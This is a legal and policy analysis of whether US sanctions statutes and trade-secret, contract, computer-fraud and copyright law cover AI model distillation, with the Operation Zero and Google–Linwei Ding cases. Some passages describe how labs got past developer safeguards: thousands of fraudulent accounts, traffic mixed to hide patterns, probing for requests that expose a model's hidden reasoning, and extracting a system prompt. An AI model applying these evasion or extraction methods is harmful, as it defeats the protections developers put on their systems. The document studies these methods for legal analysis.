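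OFAC often sanctions Chinese companies under other programmes. The consultancy AlixPartners counted more than 230 Chinese people and organisations designated in 2025 under programmes concerning Russia, Iran and North Korea. Most were accused of helping those countries evade sanctions or export controls, which officials can often trace through shipping and payment records. Linking a hack to the company that later profited from it is harder, and blocking a large technology company would cost American investors and suppliers more than blocking a small trader in Hong Kong.

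The best precedents for theft of knowledge concern Iran and Russia. In March 2018 the Treasury blocked Iran's Mabna Institute, whose hackers had used professors' stolen passwords to take research from hundreds of universities. In February 2026 the Treasury used the cyber-sanctions order against Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools, over stolen American trade secrets, as Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* reports. For the Google theft, the government instead used the 2022 trade-secret law, sanctioning five Chinese entities linked to Ding in October 2026, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

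### Questions asked through a false account

Case C is more difficult because the lab does not break into anything in the usual sense. The activity is still plainly cyber-enabled, and it seems to closely fit the order's definition of misappropriation, which covers taking or obtaining something "by improper means, without permission or consent, or under false pretenses". The Treasury has applied the order to deception before. In June 2020 it blocked six Nigerians over schemes that included posing as company executives or romantic partners to persuade Americans to send money. The victims made the payments themselves, so the order can apply to a thief who does not break into a computer.

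It is less clear whether distillation is "malicious", as the declared emergency requires. In its guidance, OFAC (2016) said that malicious activities include unauthorised access and "circumventing one or more protection measures", such as bypassing a firewall. It also said that the order is not meant to interfere with legitimate academic or business activity. The accused labs' methods look much more like circumvention than ordinary use. Just Security reports that one proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic to hide the pattern, and that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. The case for sanctioning a researcher who used an account in their own name and broke one of the terms of service would be much weaker.

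The main uncertainty is what the lab took. The developer's training methods are confidential, but its model's answers go to any customer who asks, and it is disputed whether those answers can reveal a trade secret. The order no longer requires a trade secret. It covers "proprietary or business confidential information", and the "or" suggests that information can be proprietary without being secret. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, used similar language in July when he condemned covert distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That was a political statement, and OFAC would still have to explain which information belonged to the developer once it had sent the answers to a customer.

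Officials could argue instead that a model's abilities are an "economic resource". The order does not define the term. European sanctions law, which also pairs it with "funds", defines it to include intangible assets that can be used to obtain money, goods or services. A model's ability to write software would fit this definition. The Treasury also read the term broadly when it blocked the Mabna Institute, describing the stolen academic material as economic resources.

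A lab could reasonably reply that "economic resources" appears beside "funds", which suggests things that the owner loses when someone takes them, and Anthropic still has Claude. It could also reply that if the term covered every valuable ability, there would have been little reason to list intellectual property and proprietary information separately. A narrower theory avoids some of these objections by treating computing time as the resource taken. Each answer from Claude uses computing time, which is scarce and expensive, and the lab obtained that time under false pretences. But if the lab paid the normal price, the developer lost only its right to refuse the customer, and officials would struggle to present that as a threat to the United States.

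The unauthorised-access clause may be a better route, because OFAC would not have to decide what the lab took or who owned it. OFAC would have to show that the lab's activities related to gaining access without authorisation, and that they posed a significant threat. A strong example would be a lab that opens an account under a false name after the developer has banned it, from a country where the developer sells no access. Just Security similarly suggests that, in criminal law, an unauthorised-access charge may fit distillation better than a trade-secret charge. The lab would argue that its access was authorised because the developer's system accepted its password and payment.

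These arguments remain untried. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, and threatened sanctions. The US government does not appear to have designated anyone for distillation since then, under this order or any other.

Just Security says the existing order "might reach" distillation but prefers a new one, partly because a special order would send a clearer message and partly because the existing one allows only blocking. OFAC can soften blocking with a general licence, which weakens the second objection. It did this for Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), which is blocked under the order but also issues the permits that companies need to import some electronics into Russia. OFAC lets Americans apply and pay for those permits. It could similarly block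 a lab but license all dealings with it except cloud computing. It could also use the new executives clause to block a lab's managers without blocking the lab itself, though the lab would be blocked too if one of those managers owned half of it. The order also bars foreigners who meet its criteria from entering the United States, which might matter to researchers who attend conferences there.

### The 2014 law on economic espionage in cyberspace

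Congress authorised similar sanctions three months before Obama signed the order. Section 1637 of the annual defence act, now section 1708 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, became law on 19 December 2014. SanctionLaw's *The New Sanctions Noone is Talking About* noted that it drew little attention because the government was changing its policies on Cuba and Ukraine that week. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence who co-chaired a commission on intellectual-property theft, urged the administration to use it vigorously, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research (2015). There appears to be no record of any listing under section 1637.

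The statute lets the president block any foreign person who knowingly requests, carries out, supports or benefits from a significant theft of American technology or proprietary information through espionage in cyberspace. "Espionage" here includes obtaining proprietary information "by fraud, artifice, or deception", copying it without the owner's permission, and knowingly buying it from someone who stole it, whether or not a spy or a foreign government is involved.

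This covers companies that profit from another's theft more broadly than the order does. A company need only have knowingly benefited from the theft, and "knowingly" includes cases in which it should have known. A buyer of suspicious transcripts could not avoid sanctions by choosing not to ask where they came from.

It is narrower for distillation, because proprietary information counts only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it confidential and the public could not readily obtain it by proper means. Stolen weights easily pass that test, since the definition expressly includes source code and data derived from investment in research, but the answers Claude gives to millions of customers may not. The theft must also be "significant", a condition that Biden removed from the order's theft clause.

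The order and the statute are legally separate. Obama did not cite section 1708 in the order, and OFAC's 2022 regulations do not list it among their sources of authority. The statute directs the president to act "pursuant to" IEEPA but does not specify whether that requires a declared emergency. This ambiguity hardly matters while the cyber emergency is in force.

Section 1708 may be most useful in court, because it gives the clear congressional permission that three justices looked for in the tariff case. It allows the president to freeze the property of foreigners who steal American technology by computer, including by deception. A president who cited it alongside the cyber-sanctions order would have a stronger defence than one who relied on emergency powers alone, at least where the stolen material was confidential.

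## How does the 2022 law on trade-secret theft work?

Section 1708 only permits the president to act, but the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) requires the president to name foreign beneficiaries of trade-secret theft every year and to sanction them, however the theft took place. Congress passed the act in December 2022, President Biden signed it on 5 January 2023, and it is now section 1709 of title 50. The government did not use it until February 2026, when it sanctioned a Russian dealer in hacking tools. The second use, in October 2026, concerned AI secrets that an engineer took from Google.

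### The report that starts everything

Sanctions under the act begin with a report to Congress. According to the text in PolicyRisk's *Imposition of Sanctions with Respect to Theft of Trade Secrets*, the president must send the report to four committees, two in each chamber, within 180 days of the act's signing and at least once a year after that. The report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must describe the nature, objective and outcome of each theft.

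The act's sanctions are less mandatory than they look. The president must sanction anyone named in the latest report, but the report covers only people and companies that "the President determines" have met the act's test, so an administration can avoid sanctioning a company by leaving it out. The act also sets no penalty for a late or empty report.

The report must name any foreign person that the president determines:

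- knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of a US person's trade secrets;
- gave such a theft significant financial, material or technological support, or supplied goods or services for it;
- is an entity owned or controlled by a thief, beneficiary or supporter, or has acted for one;
- is the chief executive or a board member of a foreign company named for theft, benefit or support.

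"Knowingly" includes cases where the person should have known. The word appears only in the clause on theft and benefit, not in the clause on support, which matters a good deal to investors.

PAIPA takes its definition of a trade secret from the criminal law on economic espionage. The law firm Steptoe notes that, unlike the cyber-sanctions authorities, PAIPA applies regardless of the means of theft. A Beijing company that hired an American lab's engineer for a secret training method could face sanctions even if the engineer carried the method only in memory. The cyber-sanctions order probably wouldn't cover that case. Stolen model weights also fit PAIPA's definition easily. Whether a model's answers can be a trade secret is much less certain, and PAIPA's use against distillation depends on that question.

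The theft must also be "reasonably likely to result in", or have "materially contributed to", a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. Officials can therefore act before a likely harm occurs. The act does not define "significant" for either the theft or the threat. Steptoe expects the administration to read the threat test broadly enough to include AI. *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, an analysis by another law firm, Foley & Lardner, lists AI first among the sectors where the firm expects aggressive use. However, the corresponding parts of the cyber-sanctions order no longer include the word "significant", so PAIPA's test, as written, is now harder to meet.

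The act has two date limits. The theft must have occurred on or after 5 January 2023, so the act does not cover a company that still profits from secrets stolen in 2021. The second limit is badly drafted. Each report after the first names persons whom the president determines "during" the preceding year to have met the test. That year could refer to the theft, which would leave the government very little time to discover, investigate and report it, or to the president's determination, which would allow an older theft to count. The October 2026 sanctions, which concerned a theft in 2023, make sense only if the year refers to the determination.

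### Twelve measures for companies, none to choose from for individuals

Against a foreign company in the report, the president must use at least five of twelve measures. Their likely effect on a Chinese AI lab varies enormously:

| Measure | Likely effect on a Chinese AI lab |
|---|---|
| Block its property | Americans must freeze its assets and stop dealing with it |
| Add it to the Entity List | suppliers need a licence to send it US-controlled items, such as advanced chips |
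| Refuse Export-Import Bank support for exports to it | slight, unless it relies on US-backed credit |
| Cap loans from US financial institutions at $10 million in any 12 months | slight for a lab that borrows in China |
| Oppose loans to it from international financial institutions | almost none |
| Bar it from dealing in US government debt or holding government funds | none, because this covers only financial institutions |
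| Ban US government purchases from it | slight, since it has few if any federal customers |
| Prohibit foreign-exchange transactions under US jurisdiction | serious if it earns or spends dollars |
| Prohibit payments and credit transfers under US jurisdiction | serious for the same reason |
| Bar US persons from buying significant amounts of its shares or debt | serious for a company with American investors |
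| Refuse visas to its officers and controlling shareholders | a nuisance, mainly for those who travel or recruit in the United States |
| Apply any of these measures to its top executives | depends on their assets and travel |

The minimum of five sanctions therefore does little to guarantee a severe penalty. A president could obey the law without hurting a lab by choosing the restrictions on export credit, international loans, government purchases and visas, along with the cap on bank loans. A harsher response could start with a full asset freeze, which already covers most of what the other financial measures prohibit.

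The president has no choice of sanctions for individuals. He must block the property of any foreign individual named in the report, who also becomes ineligible to enter the United States and may lose any existing visa. A company can therefore lose some minor privileges while its chief executive's assets are frozen. Read literally, the act requires the report to name the whole foreign board of a company that stole secrets, because it lists directors as a separate category and then requires the report to say whether each one took part. That would be drastic for a company the size of Alibaba. Steptoe more cautiously describes being named as a risk for directors. The government does not seem to treat it as automatic, since its October list contained companies but no executives.

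To waive any of this, the president need only determine that the waiver serves the national interest. The president must explain the waiver to the committees within 15 days of issuing it, but the committees do not vote on it.

PAIPA also forbids sanctions on importing goods. "Good" means almost any physical article or product but excludes technical data. A chip made from stolen designs could therefore still enter the country, while online access to a model built with stolen secrets would probably not count as a good. The exception does little for a lab that sells only software, but it would matter more to Alibaba, whose other businesses sell physical products. To stop such imports, Foley & Lardner recommends that victims of theft use section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, under which the US International Trade Commission can exclude goods that embody stolen trade secrets. Most of these cases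 take about 16 to 18 months. The commission does not need jurisdiction over the foreign manufacturer, because its order applies to the goods.

The act uses IEEPA's powers, and people who violate the sanctions face IEEPA's penalties. It has no procedure for removing a company from the list, apart from the waiver, and does not specify what happens to a company that one report names and the next omits. The section expires on 5 January 2030, and only Congress can extend it. If Congress does not, the government will presumably have to drop its PAIPA sanctions or find another legal basis for them.

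### Three years without a case

The first report was due in early July 2023, but President Biden did not assign the work to anyone until 19 July 2024. In a memorandum that PolicyRisk reproduces with the statute, he made the secretary of state responsible for the report, the choice of measures and any waiver, and the Treasury responsible for freezing individuals' property. He also told the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the commerce secretary to send the State Department relevant information at least 90 days before each report was due.

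The act's starting date explains part of the remaining delay. Thefts before 2023 did not count, and thefts of this kind can take years to discover and prove. Police arrested the Google engineer, Linwei Ding, in March 2024, and the verdict did not come until January 2026.

Steptoe observes that earlier administrations had not typically used either PAIPA or the cyber-sanctions order against trade-secret theft. The act's design may have added to their reluctance. An official who wants to name a Chinese company in the report as a warning cannot do so without also triggering sanctions, or a waiver that the president has to justify to Congress, so it is easier to leave the company out. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) also notes that PAIPA gives private companies no established channel for reporting a theft, though the firm now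 advises victims to approach the government anyway.

### Operation Zero

The act's Senate sponsors had made clear that China was a primary target, according to King & Spalding, but the first company named under it was Russian. The company, Matrix LLC, is based in St Petersburg and trades as Operation Zero. It brokers exploits, which are techniques for breaking into devices through flaws in their software. The most valuable are "zero-days", which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the company marketed its exploits to customers outside NATO and to foreign intelligence agencies.

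Operation Zero's supplier in this case was an insider, Peter Williams, an Australian who had run Trenchant, the division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that deals in spyware and zero-days. Williams sold Operation Zero eight exploit components for cryptocurrency. His employer had made them exclusively for the US government and selected allies. Operation Zero then resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to an OFAC statement that MeriTalk quotes. Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of trade-secret theft in October 2025.

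On 24 February 2026, a federal court in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The same day, the State Department used PAIPA to sanction Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and Special Technology Services, a company Zelenyuk had set up in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get around US sanctions on Russian bank accounts. OFAC also blocked all three that day under the cyber-sanctions order, along with four associates, including Zelenyuk's assistant and a suspected member of the Trickbot cybercrime group.

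For the two companies, the State Department chose the asset freeze, the cap on bank loans, and the bans on foreign-exchange transactions, banking transactions, and investment. These measures added little in practice because OFAC's order of the same day already blocked all the companies' property within U.S. jurisdiction. PAIPA could still help as a second legal basis if someone challenged the use of the cyber-sanctions order. That order requires a cyber-enabled theft, and a lawyer might argue that an executive who sells an employer's tools is a traditional dishonest insider, but that argument would make no difference under PAIPA.

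The case also shows how the act could apply to a lab that buys stolen AI technology. Neither company stole the secrets directly from L3Harris. One bought them from an insider, and the other belonged to the buyer. A lab that paid an engineer for a copy of a frontier model's weights would be in much the same position as Operation Zero, except that it would probably use the weights instead of reselling them.

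### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding was a software engineer at Google. VOA (2026) describes trial evidence that Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files from Google's network to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files concerned the chips and systems on which Google runs its AI work, including the architecture of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), according to *USA* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik. The State Department describes the material as "super intelligence" technology, but it did not include the weights of a Google model.

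While still working at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, in 2023. Prosecutors said Ding told potential investors that Zhisuan could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer. Around the same time, Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government and promised to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power.

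On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Both sets of charges rested on the same conduct, but economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. The prosecution's evidence for this included the talent application and Ding's references to Chinese policy in investor presentations.

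On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions but left his theft convictions in place. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, which would be an unusual way to describe a state operation. In September Ding was sentenced to 12 months, about a seventh of Williams's sentence. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), and Ding is appealing the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company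 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The acquittal did not prevent sanctions, because PAIPA requires no link to a foreign government. A purely commercial theft is enough if it is significant and threatens American security or the economy. But anyone disputing that this theft was significant could use the judge's words as support.

### The October sanctions

On 19 October 2026 the State Department named five Chinese entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) sets out its grounds for each of them:

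| Entity | What it is | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology | Ding's start-up | knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft |
| Qiji Chuangtan Beijing Investment Management (MiraclePlus) | venture capital firm that runs a start-up incubator | gave significant support |
| Qiji Chuangtan Phase I | fund that MiraclePlus manages | owned or controlled by MiraclePlus |
| Qiji Chuangtan Phase II | fund that MiraclePlus manages | owned or controlled by MiraclePlus |
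| Qiji Chuangtan Zhiyuan | partnership that Phase I wholly owns | owned or controlled by MiraclePlus |

Ding had applied to the MiraclePlus incubator, citing his experience with Google's internal systems and saying Zhisuan could reproduce them for use in China. MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. Beijing objected to the sanctions the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

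Ding was not on the list, probably because PAIPA's definition of a foreign person excludes anyone in the United States. The act therefore did not cover the thief, though it did cover the company founded to exploit the theft. If Ding returned to China, the government could add Ding to the list.

The State Department said that the theft "occurred on or after January 5, 2023", as the act requires, but only part of it did. Ding had been uploading files for about eight months when Biden signed the act, and continued for roughly three more. The government can rely on those later uploads and on the download in December 2023. The act is harder to apply to secrets that Ding took in 2022, unless downloading them again counts as a new theft.

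The government chose the same measures for all five entities as it had in February. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists a freeze, the $10 million cap on bank loans, and the bans on foreign-exchange transactions, banking transactions and investment. The measures did not include placement on the Entity List, although the stolen secrets concerned AI hardware.

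### Why OFAC did not use the SDN List

OFAC's notice blocks all property of each of the five entities and prohibits all transactions with them, "except for the importation of goods". OFAC put the five on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, a separate list for targets subject to particular measures chosen from a statute. VOA wrongly inferred from this listing that the sanctions were non-blocking, as sanctions on that list usually are.

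OFAC does not explain why it uses a separate list, but the import exception is probably the reason, because it means that PAIPA does not allow a ban quite as complete as an SDN listing normally signals. Operation Zero was on the SDN List because OFAC had also blocked it under the cyber-sanctions order, which has no exception for imports.

After the February action, King & Spalding advised companies to check their customers and suppliers against the SDN List. But in October, a company that screened only that list could have paid MiraclePlus without receiving a warning.

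OFAC also issued two general licences. The first, as its title indicates, authorises transactions of the kinds that OFAC's cyber-sanctions regulations already permit. The second gives people three months, until 19 January 2027, to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus, the three linked entities and certain companies in which they hold a majority. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) points out that the second licence does not cover Ding's start-up, Zhisuan, so anyone doing business with it had to stop at once. MiraclePlus, as an incubator, has many more partners than Zhisuan who had nothing to do with the theft.

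### What follows for investors

The designation of MiraclePlus is the more novel part of the October action. Governments often sanction companies that use stolen goods, but here the United States also sanctioned a company's early investor, without finding that the investor took anything from Google, as EconoTimes notes.

PAIPA allows the government to sanction an investor on two grounds. The first is that the investor benefited from the theft, for example because its shares rose in value, and knew or should have known what was happening. The second is that the investor gave the theft significant support, and this ground does not require the government to show knowledge. The State Department chose the second. On the public account, it might have been able to show knowledge too, since a founder's offer to reproduce Google's internal infrastructure gives an investor reason to ask how the founder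 would do it.

MiraclePlus could object that its money supported a company and not a theft. Ding began copying files in 2022, before Zhisuan existed, and did not need seed capital to do so. The government's best reply is that the theft continued into December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files again, and that the money was meant to turn stolen files into a product. This reading would make the support clause broad enough to cover anyone who provided significant funding to a company that used stolen secrets, including an investor who had asked sensible questions and received false answers. The government chooses whom to name and might well spare such an investor, but the act itself offers no defence for people who took care.

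The clause on ownership and control also matters for venture funds, where outside investors normally provide most of the money and the management firm makes the decisions. OFAC's 50 percent rule depends only on ownership, so it might not have covered the two MiraclePlus funds when OFAC blocked the firm. Under PAIPA, the State Department could name the funds because MiraclePlus controls them.

Other start-ups in the funds' portfolios can continue to operate, because an incubator usually takes a small stake in each company, well below the 50% at which OFAC would treat the start-up as blocked too. But an American investor cannot buy the funds' shares in such a company, and a start-up that sells itself to an American buyer cannot simply send the funds their part of the price. Mr. Sanctions, a blog that republishes OFAC's updates, lists the two funds' alternative names as Miracle Plus RMB Fund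 I and II, which suggests that they raise and invest yuan, so their direct losses from a dollar freeze may be modest. Their start-ups may lose more if American investors decide that a company with a sanctioned shareholder is not worth the legal trouble.

The same reasoning would apply to a larger AI lab's strategic investors, cloud companies that accept shares in exchange for computing time, and state-backed funds. Steptoe and Foley & Lardner warn foreign companies to check new employees from competitors, and Foley & Lardner also advises checking joint-venture partners and suppliers. After October, investors have reason to run the same checks before they fund a founder who has just left an American lab.

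## Is copying a model through its answers theft of a trade secret?

Linwei Ding copied files, so prosecutors could point to the documents that held Google's secrets. A lab that distils Claude copies only answers, which Anthropic sends to paying customers. PAIPA covers the lab only if those answers contain or reveal a trade secret. No court has said that they do, according to *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by Variant, an investment firm that openly favours distillation. But PAIPA uses the same definition of a trade secret as the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue over stolen secrets, so civil cases offer some guidance.

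The argument that distillation is theft has four premises:

1. The developer has secret information, such as model weights, training methods or the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.
2. The model's outputs disclose or embody some of that information.
3. The developer took reasonable steps to keep it secret.
4. The copier obtained it by improper means.

All four must be true. The second is the hardest to prove. The public complaints are mostly about fake accounts, which mainly help prove the fourth.

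### What is the secret?

Every leading developer has trade secrets. In the Beck Reed Riden article *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the litigator Sarah Tishler concludes that weights and training methods comfortably meet the legal definition. But a claimant also has to identify the secret the defendant took. IAPS suggests in its memo on distillation that a model's capabilities, extracted in aggregate, may qualify as a trade secret.

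Courts have rejected claims that describe a secret too loosely. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a software company that had described what its program did but not the methods behind it. According to JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*, the court cited a comparison to accusing someone of stealing a secret apple pie recipe without identifying the recipe. In January 2026, another appeals court rejected a business-analytics company's claim to 14 secrets because the company had not clearly defined them (WilmerHale, 2026).

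The term "capabilities" has the same weakness. Writing software is something Claude does, and Anthropic advertises it. The secret would have to be whatever enables Claude to do it.

Distillation might involve theft of a trade secret even if the model's answers are not secret. Suppose an engineer leaves a developer knowing which questions draw out its model's best abilities most efficiently, and a rival uses that knowledge to plan its campaign. Beck Reed Riden suggests that the method of questioning may itself be a trade secret, even if every individual question was permissible. That would be an ordinary case about a departing employee.

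### Do the answers reveal it?

Distillation does not reveal the original model's weights, and the developer of the copy may learn nothing about how the original works inside. Sokhansanj (2026) makes the best legal case against calling this theft in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, arguing that ordinary outputs are hard to describe as secret, however many a lab collects, because anyone with an account can get them.

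The main precedent on the other side is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife had a proprietary database of life-insurance premiums, and the public could look up individual quotes online. A competitor used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit held that the database could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, and that using a bot to gather more than any person could "may well be" improper. It left the trial court to decide whether the scraping was improper, as the law firm Winston & Strawn notes. The trial court found that it was and awarded damages, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman*. The appeals court affirmed in 2024.

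Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj disagrees, because the case concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. His distinction seems right for weights, because a competitor can't assemble Claude's weights from its answers, however many it collects. Each quote was a piece of Compulife's database, so a competitor with enough quotes had all or much of it.

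*Compulife* would be more useful if the secret were a collection of data. Toner told the Senate that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Developers train models on text written by other models, and that text can be secret. A claimant would still have to show that the lab had recreated a substantial part of the developer's dataset, rather than produced a new one of the same kind.

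Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for a trade secret than either. Many models write out their working before they answer, and developers often withhold this text or show only a summary, partly because it is excellent training data for rivals. Sokhansanj accepted in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full, non-public reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they could. Anthropic supplied some in September, reporting that DeepSeek and Moonshot had recovered reasoning that its systems normally withhold or summarise, and that Alibaba and Zhipu had also collected Claude's reasoning for training. One lab, which Anthropic did not name in that passage, tried more than twelve thousand requests to find ones that would expose the reasoning, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

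If Anthropic's account is correct, these labs obtained information that ordinary customers could not get, and it was valuable partly because competitors lacked it. The labs could argue that the reasoning was about their own questions and did not exist until they asked them. That seems a weak defence, since a company can keep a document secret from the moment it creates it. Alibaba has a better defence because its operators got Claude to write out reasoning within its visible answers. Alibaba could say that this was another kind of answer, not a copy of something Anthropic had withheld.

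### Did the developer protect it?

The law requires only reasonable protection, so a successful theft does not prove the owner was careless. Anthropic says it blocks suspicious requests, bans accounts, makes some users prove their identity, and summarises or encrypts Claude's reasoning. These measures would probably count as reasonable protection for the reasoning, at least from the date Anthropic introduced them. A developer could not claim secrecy for reasoning it had previously shown customers in full.

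Ordinary answers are different, because Anthropic does not try to keep them secret from the customer who asked. Variant points out that Anthropic's terms give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. The terms restrict what customers may do with the answers, but a promise not to train a competing model does not require customers to keep the answers confidential. Variant also cites *Cvent v. Eventbrite*, a 2010 case in which a claim over scraped web pages failed because anyone could reach the pages and the terms of use were hard to find. A developer's terms are much more prominent, since customers usually have to accept them to open an account.

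### Reverse engineering and improper means

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and electronic espionage. The definition expressly excludes reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made. A company may buy a rival's engine, take it apart and build a better one. A lab that pays for Claude and studies its answers can argue that it is doing much the same.

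One reply is that the customer never owns the model. In *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, legallayer argues that access through a developer's servers is possession "with strings" because the customer accepted conditions, so it cannot claim a freedom meant for outright owners. Courts have often enforced contracts that forbid reverse engineering, but that does not settle whether breaking one is an improper means of acquiring a secret, which Tishler considers an open question. The only breach of duty that the statute lists as an improper means is a breach of a duty of secrecy.

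False accounts fit the definition of improper means more easily because it lists misrepresentation. A lab that invents customers to get around a ban did not acquire its access fairly, so it probably loses the protection for reverse engineering too. It also cannot defend itself by arguing that it never promised Anthropic anything. *Compulife* established, under Florida's version of the law, that a defendant who acquires a secret by improper means can be liable for using it even if the defendant owed the owner no earlier duty.

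The number of requests alone is less persuasive. Using a bot on Compulife's website was an abuse of the site, but Anthropic sells access to its models for use by other companies' software and charges by usage. An honest customer may also send ten million requests.

OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, came close to getting a ruling on part of this question. In February 2025 it accused a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, of impersonating a medical provider in Florida to get into its system. Pathway then allegedly tricked the model into revealing how it worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). The target was the system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell a model how to behave. The case would have been simpler than one about distillation, because a model that outputs its system prompt has plainly disclosed it.

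Pathway replied that it had only asked questions through a public interface and that this was lawful reverse engineering. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims but kept its contract claim, so the court never decided whether the questioning was improper, as Steptoe explains. OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. A second suit, against Veracity Health, ended in a settlement. In the remaining case, OpenEvidence accuses Doximity of using fake healthcare credentials. Variant lists that case as a current test of the trade-secret theory.

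### Contract, computer fraud and copyright

Breach of contract is the simplest claim, because the leading developers' terms forbid this use of their outputs, and Anthropic's also require accurate account details. But a contract binds only the parties to it, so a lab that buys answers from a reseller may not have breached any contract with Anthropic.

Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that is really about copying. In *X v. Bright Data* (2024), a court dismissed a contract claim over scraped posts partly for this reason. When Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping, Anthropic made a similar argument, saying that Reddit's contract claims were really copyright claims. A federal judge disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to a state court. If Anthropic sued a distiller for breach of contract, it could still argue that copyright law does not override its claim, but the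 distiller's lawyers would quote its earlier position.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes access to a computer without authorisation. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaking a website's terms is not usually enough to violate the Act, but returning through a false account after a ban may be. Anthropic also reports that the proxy services that supply the labs often use API keys (passwords for software) stolen from legitimate customers. That resembles the conduct in *United States v. Cuomo*, which Sokhansanj cites, where an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public website to extract protected records.

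This theory, like the unauthorised-access clause of the cyber-sanctions order, fits the February campaigns better than trade-secret law does. But a private claimant must also prove at least $5,000 in losses, and courts disagree about which losses count.

Copyright is the weakest of the three. US copyright law protects only works by human authors, which rules out most of what a model writes, and a distiller never copies the developer's code. A developer that sued anyway would face a fair use defence, which permits some unlicensed copying, especially for a new purpose. Anthropic has relied on that defence itself, and a court accepted it for training Claude on books.

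### The same answers, obtained in three ways

Suppose that three foreign companies each obtain a million of Claude's answers to programming questions and train a competing model on them. The first pays Anthropic under its own name, from a country where Claude is on sale. The second buys access from a reseller. The third collects the answers through 20,000 false accounts, opened after Anthropic banned it. The likely results depend on whether the companies also obtain hidden reasoning:

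| Company | Ordinary answers only | Answers with hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | breach of contract, but probably no theft | uncertain, because it had honest access but evaded a safeguard |
| Reseller's customer | probably no theft, and perhaps no contract with Anthropic | possible theft if it knew or had reason to know how the reseller got the reasoning |
| User of false accounts | breach of contract and possible computer fraud, but a doubtful trade-secret claim | the strongest trade-secret claim |

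The third company behaves much worse than the first, but in the middle column both end up with the same text. Fraud satisfies the fourth premise, but it cannot make an answer secret if Anthropic would have sold that answer to someone else. The best argument against the third company would be, as in *Compulife*, that a million answers together form something no honest customer could have assembled. The problem with that argument is that the first company assembled the same collection by paying for it.

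For the second company, much depends on the circumstances of the sale. A price far below Anthropic's, or an offer of Claude in a country where Anthropic does not sell it, would give the buyer reason to ask questions. Where the misappropriation took place could also matter in a civil suit. In September 2025 a court dismissed a Defend Trade Secrets Act claim by Whaleco, which operates the shopping site Temu, against its rival Shein. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that all the alleged misappropriation took place in China, and that Whaleco had identified no act in the United States that furthered it. A lab that bought transcripts from a Chinese data vendor might raise the same defence. The defence would not help against PAIPA, which does not require such an act in the United States.

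### Should the government use PAIPA anyway?

IAPS wants the government to assess the merits of sanctioning DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and their principals under PAIPA. It argues that developers can detect distillation but cannot punish it, so these labs have little reason to stop. It also suggests using PAIPA's support clause against the proxy services that run false accounts. IAPS concedes that treating extracted capabilities as a trade secret "would be a novel interpretation".

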